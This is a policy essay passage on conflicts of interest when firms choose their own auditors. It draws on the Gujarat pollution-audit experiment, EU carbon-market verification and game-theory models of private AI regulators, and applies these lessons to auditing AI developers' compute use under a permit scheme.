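The number of permits a developer must surrender depends on a report of how much compute it used, however well a registry protects the permits themselves. In most countries in the EU carbon market, a factory chooses and pays the verifier that checks its report. A strict verifier may lose the contract to a more lenient one. If a false report passes, the factory saves allowances and the verifier keeps a customer, so neither has a reason to complain.

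The developer in the earlier example saved $25 million by understating how fast its chips ran. If an audit costs $1 million, the auditor's findings matter far more to the developer than the fee. The developer doesn't need a bribe to influence the auditor, because it can hire a different one next year.

The same conflict exists in finance, where companies that issue bonds often pay for their own credit ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

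In 2002, the United States put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies kept choosing and paying their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

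### Cheap audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to commission an audit every year, because the pollution board's inspections were not enforcing the limits. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to include qualified engineers and scientists, renew their certification every two years and audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could ban firms for filing false reports and close plants for failing to submit a report.

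Prices suggested that many audits were not real. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000. Auditors could not have taken all the required readings at such prices, and a regulator with no technical staff could have noticed this from the invoices.

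### Changing who hires the auditor

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this type of audit. During 2009 and 2010, 240 of them kept the old system and 233 joined a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report concluded.
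- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they had no future contracts to protect.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

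Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare honest measurements with auditors' reports under both systems.

The table shows the share of particulate readings from boiler smoke that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| | Auditors' reports | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
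| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have preferred numbers that passed without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported about 85%. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, though the first column of the table suggests that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

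Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. They reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

### Honest reports and cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the change was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had broken the limits before.

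The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so a plant slightly over had little to fear from an honest report. These penalties included cutting off a plant's water or electricity, which the board had done to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less under a regulator that never imposed such penalties.

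The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but something else might have changed at the same time. The four changes also probably depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats the readings. If the regulator assigns the auditors but lets the fee fall to 24,000 rupees, the auditors cannot afford to do the work.

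Auditors earned about $420 more per plant under the new system than under the old one, and the repeat visits cost extra. The researchers raised the money themselves. A permanent system would need a compulsory levy on plants, since few would volunteer to pay for a stricter audit.

In a permit market, a company saves money on every ton of pollution it leaves out of its reports, so more of an auditor's customers would want leniency than under Gujarat's fixed limits. False reports would also no longer cluster just below a limit, the pattern that let researchers spot them in Gujarat.

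### Verifiers in the European carbon market

The European Court of Auditors examined the files of 150 installations in seven countries for 2008 to 2012. None of these countries required installations to change verifiers. In France and Poland, some verifiers had also helped write an installation's monitoring plan or done other work connected with it, so they might have been checking their own work.

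One Italian company's verifier reported many problems for three years, and the file did not show whether anybody had fixed them. The company then hired a new verifier, which reported none. The company may have solved the problems, or it may have looked for a more lenient verifier. Most Italian verifiers reported no problems, while most British ones reported some. In France, some verifiers recorded problems in their internal reports but left them out of the statements they sent to the regulator.

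Regulators could have asked for those internal reports, but none of the seven did. They assumed that accreditation bodies were checking the quality of the verifiers' work. In Germany, Poland and Britain, those bodies and the regulators did not share enough information, although only the regulators received all the verified reports. Verifiers' reports also had no common format, so officials could not always tell what a verifier had found or whether the company had dealt with it.

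Calel and colleagues tested whether it helped to let regulators choose the verifiers, as seven national regulators could at various times. They adapted the Gujarat method, using each installation's free allowances in place of the pollution limit. An installation that emits less than its free allowances cover does not have to buy more. If lenient verifiers were helping installations stay under that limit, fewer reports should have fallen just below it when regulators chose the verifiers. The study found no significant difference.

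This is weak evidence against appointing verifiers, because an installation has only a slight reason to aim for that number. Reporting one ton less saves one allowance whether the installation is above the number or below it. Verifiers could have approved false reports across the whole range without creating the pattern the test detects. European regulators also did not adopt Gujarat's whole package of central pay, repeated measurements and bonuses for accuracy.

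The same test gave the expected result for one power, the regulator's right to inspect sites itself. Calel and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since it was one of three powers they tested. The result does fit those from Gujarat, where auditors knew somebody might measure the same chimney a few days later. Yet of the seven regulators the European Court of Auditors examined, only Britain's inspected sites specifically for the carbon market, and it cut its inspections from about 5% of installations in 2008 to about 1% in 2012. The European Commission describes inspections as best practice in its guidance, but EU law does not require them.

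The EU has since introduced a mild rotation rule. An individual lead auditor who has checked the same installation for five years in a row, counting from 2021, must take a three-year break. One verification company planned to use the same person for four years, replace them for one year and then bring them back, which the rule allows according to European Accreditation's *Question about Rotation of EU ETS Lead Verifiers* (2025). That person could check the installation 80% of the time, compared with 63% on a cycle of five years on and three off. The company can keep its customer either way, because the rule applies only to individuals. Gujarat's stricter three-year limit applied to whole firms, and most audits there were still unreliable.

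### Private regulators and voluntary certificates

Two proposals would give private firms a larger role in governing AI. Neither involves tradable permits, but both depend on checks by private firms. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested the first, called regulatory markets, in 2019. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes how it would work. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one. The private regulators decide how to check companies, and may be able to fine them or withdraw their permission to operate.

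Clark and Hadfield hope that competition between private regulators will produce better ways of detecting unsafe behavior than a government would develop alone. But private regulators might also compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The government can limit this by withdrawing licences from regulators that miss their targets, which works best for frequent harms. If a private regulator's job is to prevent a disaster that might happen once in 20 years, it could use poor methods for a decade without missing its target.

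Under Dean Ball's voluntary scheme, companies that private certifiers approve would get protection from some lawsuits. Suppose those lawsuits cost a developer an average of $50 million a year and protection would remove that cost. The developer would stay out of the scheme if a strict certifier demanded $60 million of safety work, but would join and save $45 million if a lenient one asked for $5 million of work.

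Certifiers would therefore have a reason to demand only as much as they needed to keep their licences. A bad certificate could also do more damage here than in a permit market, because it would help protect the company from lawsuits, which can uncover evidence that an auditor missed. One safeguard would be to remove this protection from any company that misled its certifier. Even a voluntary scheme would need public authority, because only the state can grant the protection and courts would have to decide when a company had lost it.

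### Paying auditors for vigilance

Bova and colleagues use game theory to ask how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster.

Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 1, and skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 40% risk of losing everything. If both work safely, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. If only one skips safety, it wins the race and expects 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, after allowing for its speed and the risk. The other company faces the same temptation. But if both skip safety, each expects only 0.45, so both would have done better by working safely.

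If a private regulator stops every reckless company it catches, and it catches 20% of them, a company that skips safety while its rival is careful expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is still more than 0.5. If the regulator catches more than about 44%, a company expects less from skipping safety than from being careful, whatever the other company does. These figures leave out the cost of the safety work. A private regulator that falls well short of this rate may catch some offenders without changing how companies behave.

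Good detection costs money, and Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay private regulators for it. A bounty pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught.

Suppose good detection costs $1 million per company and the government offers $3 million under either system. In the model, companies see how much effort the private regulator makes before they decide how to behave. If the regulator invests in good detection, companies become careful, so under the bounty system it catches nobody and loses its $1 million. If it does not invest, companies become reckless, but it catches nobody and breaks even. The regulator therefore does better by not investing, and the bounty fails because good detection would have deterred the unsafe work it pays the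 regulator to catch.

Under the vigilant system, a private regulator that invests receives $3 million and keeps $2 million. One that does not invest keeps the full $3 million unless the government discovers what it missed, in which case it receives nothing. If the government discovers only one failure in five, the regulator that does not invest can expect 0.8 × $3 million = $2.4 million, more than it would earn by investing. For investing to pay better in this example, the government has to discover more than a third of the failures. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that vigilant incentives need a government with a strong capacity to monitor the AI market.

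A larger payment would reduce the share of failures that the government has to find, to one in six at $6 million. But Bova and colleagues warn against paying too much, because the extra checking would also slow down companies whose work carries little risk. They make an exception for AI systems that could do great harm to outsiders.

Private regulators can also become less vigilant when everything is going well. If companies stay careful for reasons of their own, a private regulator that saves the $1 million still keeps its full payment, because the government has no failures to discover. Duflo and colleagues mention that, in theory, one could change something at random and see whether the auditor reports it. A compute regulator could plant a few false entries in a developer's usage logs, with the developer's help, and withhold payment from an auditor that missed them. The developer would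 have to keep the entries secret, but it might tell an auditor it liked.

Bova and colleagues find that when the risks are uncertain, regulatory markets balance safety against unnecessary restrictions better than direct government regulation does. But their model matches companies with private regulators, so it leaves out a large part of the problem in Gujarat, which was that companies could look for lenient auditors.

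### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline comes from a December 3 meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

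The companies' promises are voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the underlying accord "nonbinding". Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, with the auditors due a month before the standards. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor may be able to confirm only that the company follows its own rules. None of the published deadlines covers which records an auditor may see, whether it reports to anyone outside the company, or what happens if it finds a serious problem.

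Each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The conflict of interest may be milder at first, because no permits or fines depend on the result, and a company that wants to find its own weaknesses has good reason to hire a strict auditor. If a government later used the same audits to decide how much each company must pay for permits, companies would immediately have a reason to prefer lenient auditors, and the auditors would already have customers they wanted to keep.

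Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if it passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

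A government evaluator cannot lose a contract by reporting bad news, and one who works inside the company may notice things that a short visit would miss. But working alongside the company's staff can make an evaluator sympathetic to them, and the evaluator may hope for a job there later. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though each would have to learn new systems after every move.

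Smugglers have allegedly already used dummy servers to fool auditors checking AI hardware for an American manufacturer. Even an honest auditor can miss fraud if it sees only what the company shows it.

### What private auditors of compute could do

Private firms could do most of the checking in a permit scheme. They could count chips, compare a developer's logs with its electricity and cloud bills, and calculate each training run's compute from both the hardware and the model. They could also test safeguards, within the limits of today's evaluations. This work needs engineers whom a government might struggle to recruit. The state would have to assign auditors, make sure they get paid and see the right records, repeat some of their work, and punish false reports.

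Audits would be easy to fund through a levy. If a dozen developers each needed a $1 million audit, the levy would have to raise $12 million, about 0.1% of the value of permits for 50 runs a year at $200 million each.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 34 audit firms in the experiment's second year, because perhaps four firms could audit a large training run. Each would deal with the same developers repeatedly, and might hope to sell them other services or be bought by one of them. The regulator should ban such sales and restrict such takeovers. It should also let a developer reject an auditor for a real conflict of interest, such as a partnership with a rival, but not for being strict.

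The law should require access, because a developer with something to hide could otherwise refuse it, as some owners of German-approved climate projects in China did. Auditors should also have to send the regulator their working papers, including records of problems that the developer has since fixed. The French verifiers' internal reports would have been much more useful to officials than the statements those officials received.

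Repeating auditors' measurements does more to deter fraud than threatening to ban the auditors. Suppose a false report saves a developer $25 million, and a ban for approving it would cost the auditor $10 million in future business. If the regulator exposes one false report in five, the fine must exceed $90 million to make the fraud unprofitable for the developer and auditor combined. Without the ban, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, so the ban makes little difference. If the regulator repeats the key measurements in every audit and exposes four false reports in five, the ban and the cost of the missing permits are enough to make the fraud unprofitable, even with no fine.

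A dozen developers are few enough for the regulator to check the audits every year, but it would need its own engineers. They could choose a few thousand chips at random, read their records directly and compare the results with the auditor's figures, without repeating the whole audit. The auditor must not know beforehand which chips they will choose.

The law should cover audit firms as well as their employees. German prosecutors could pursue only the employees of the firms that had checked the Chinese projects, and their case failed. A regulator that could fine the firm under administrative law would not have to prove which employee knew that a report was false.
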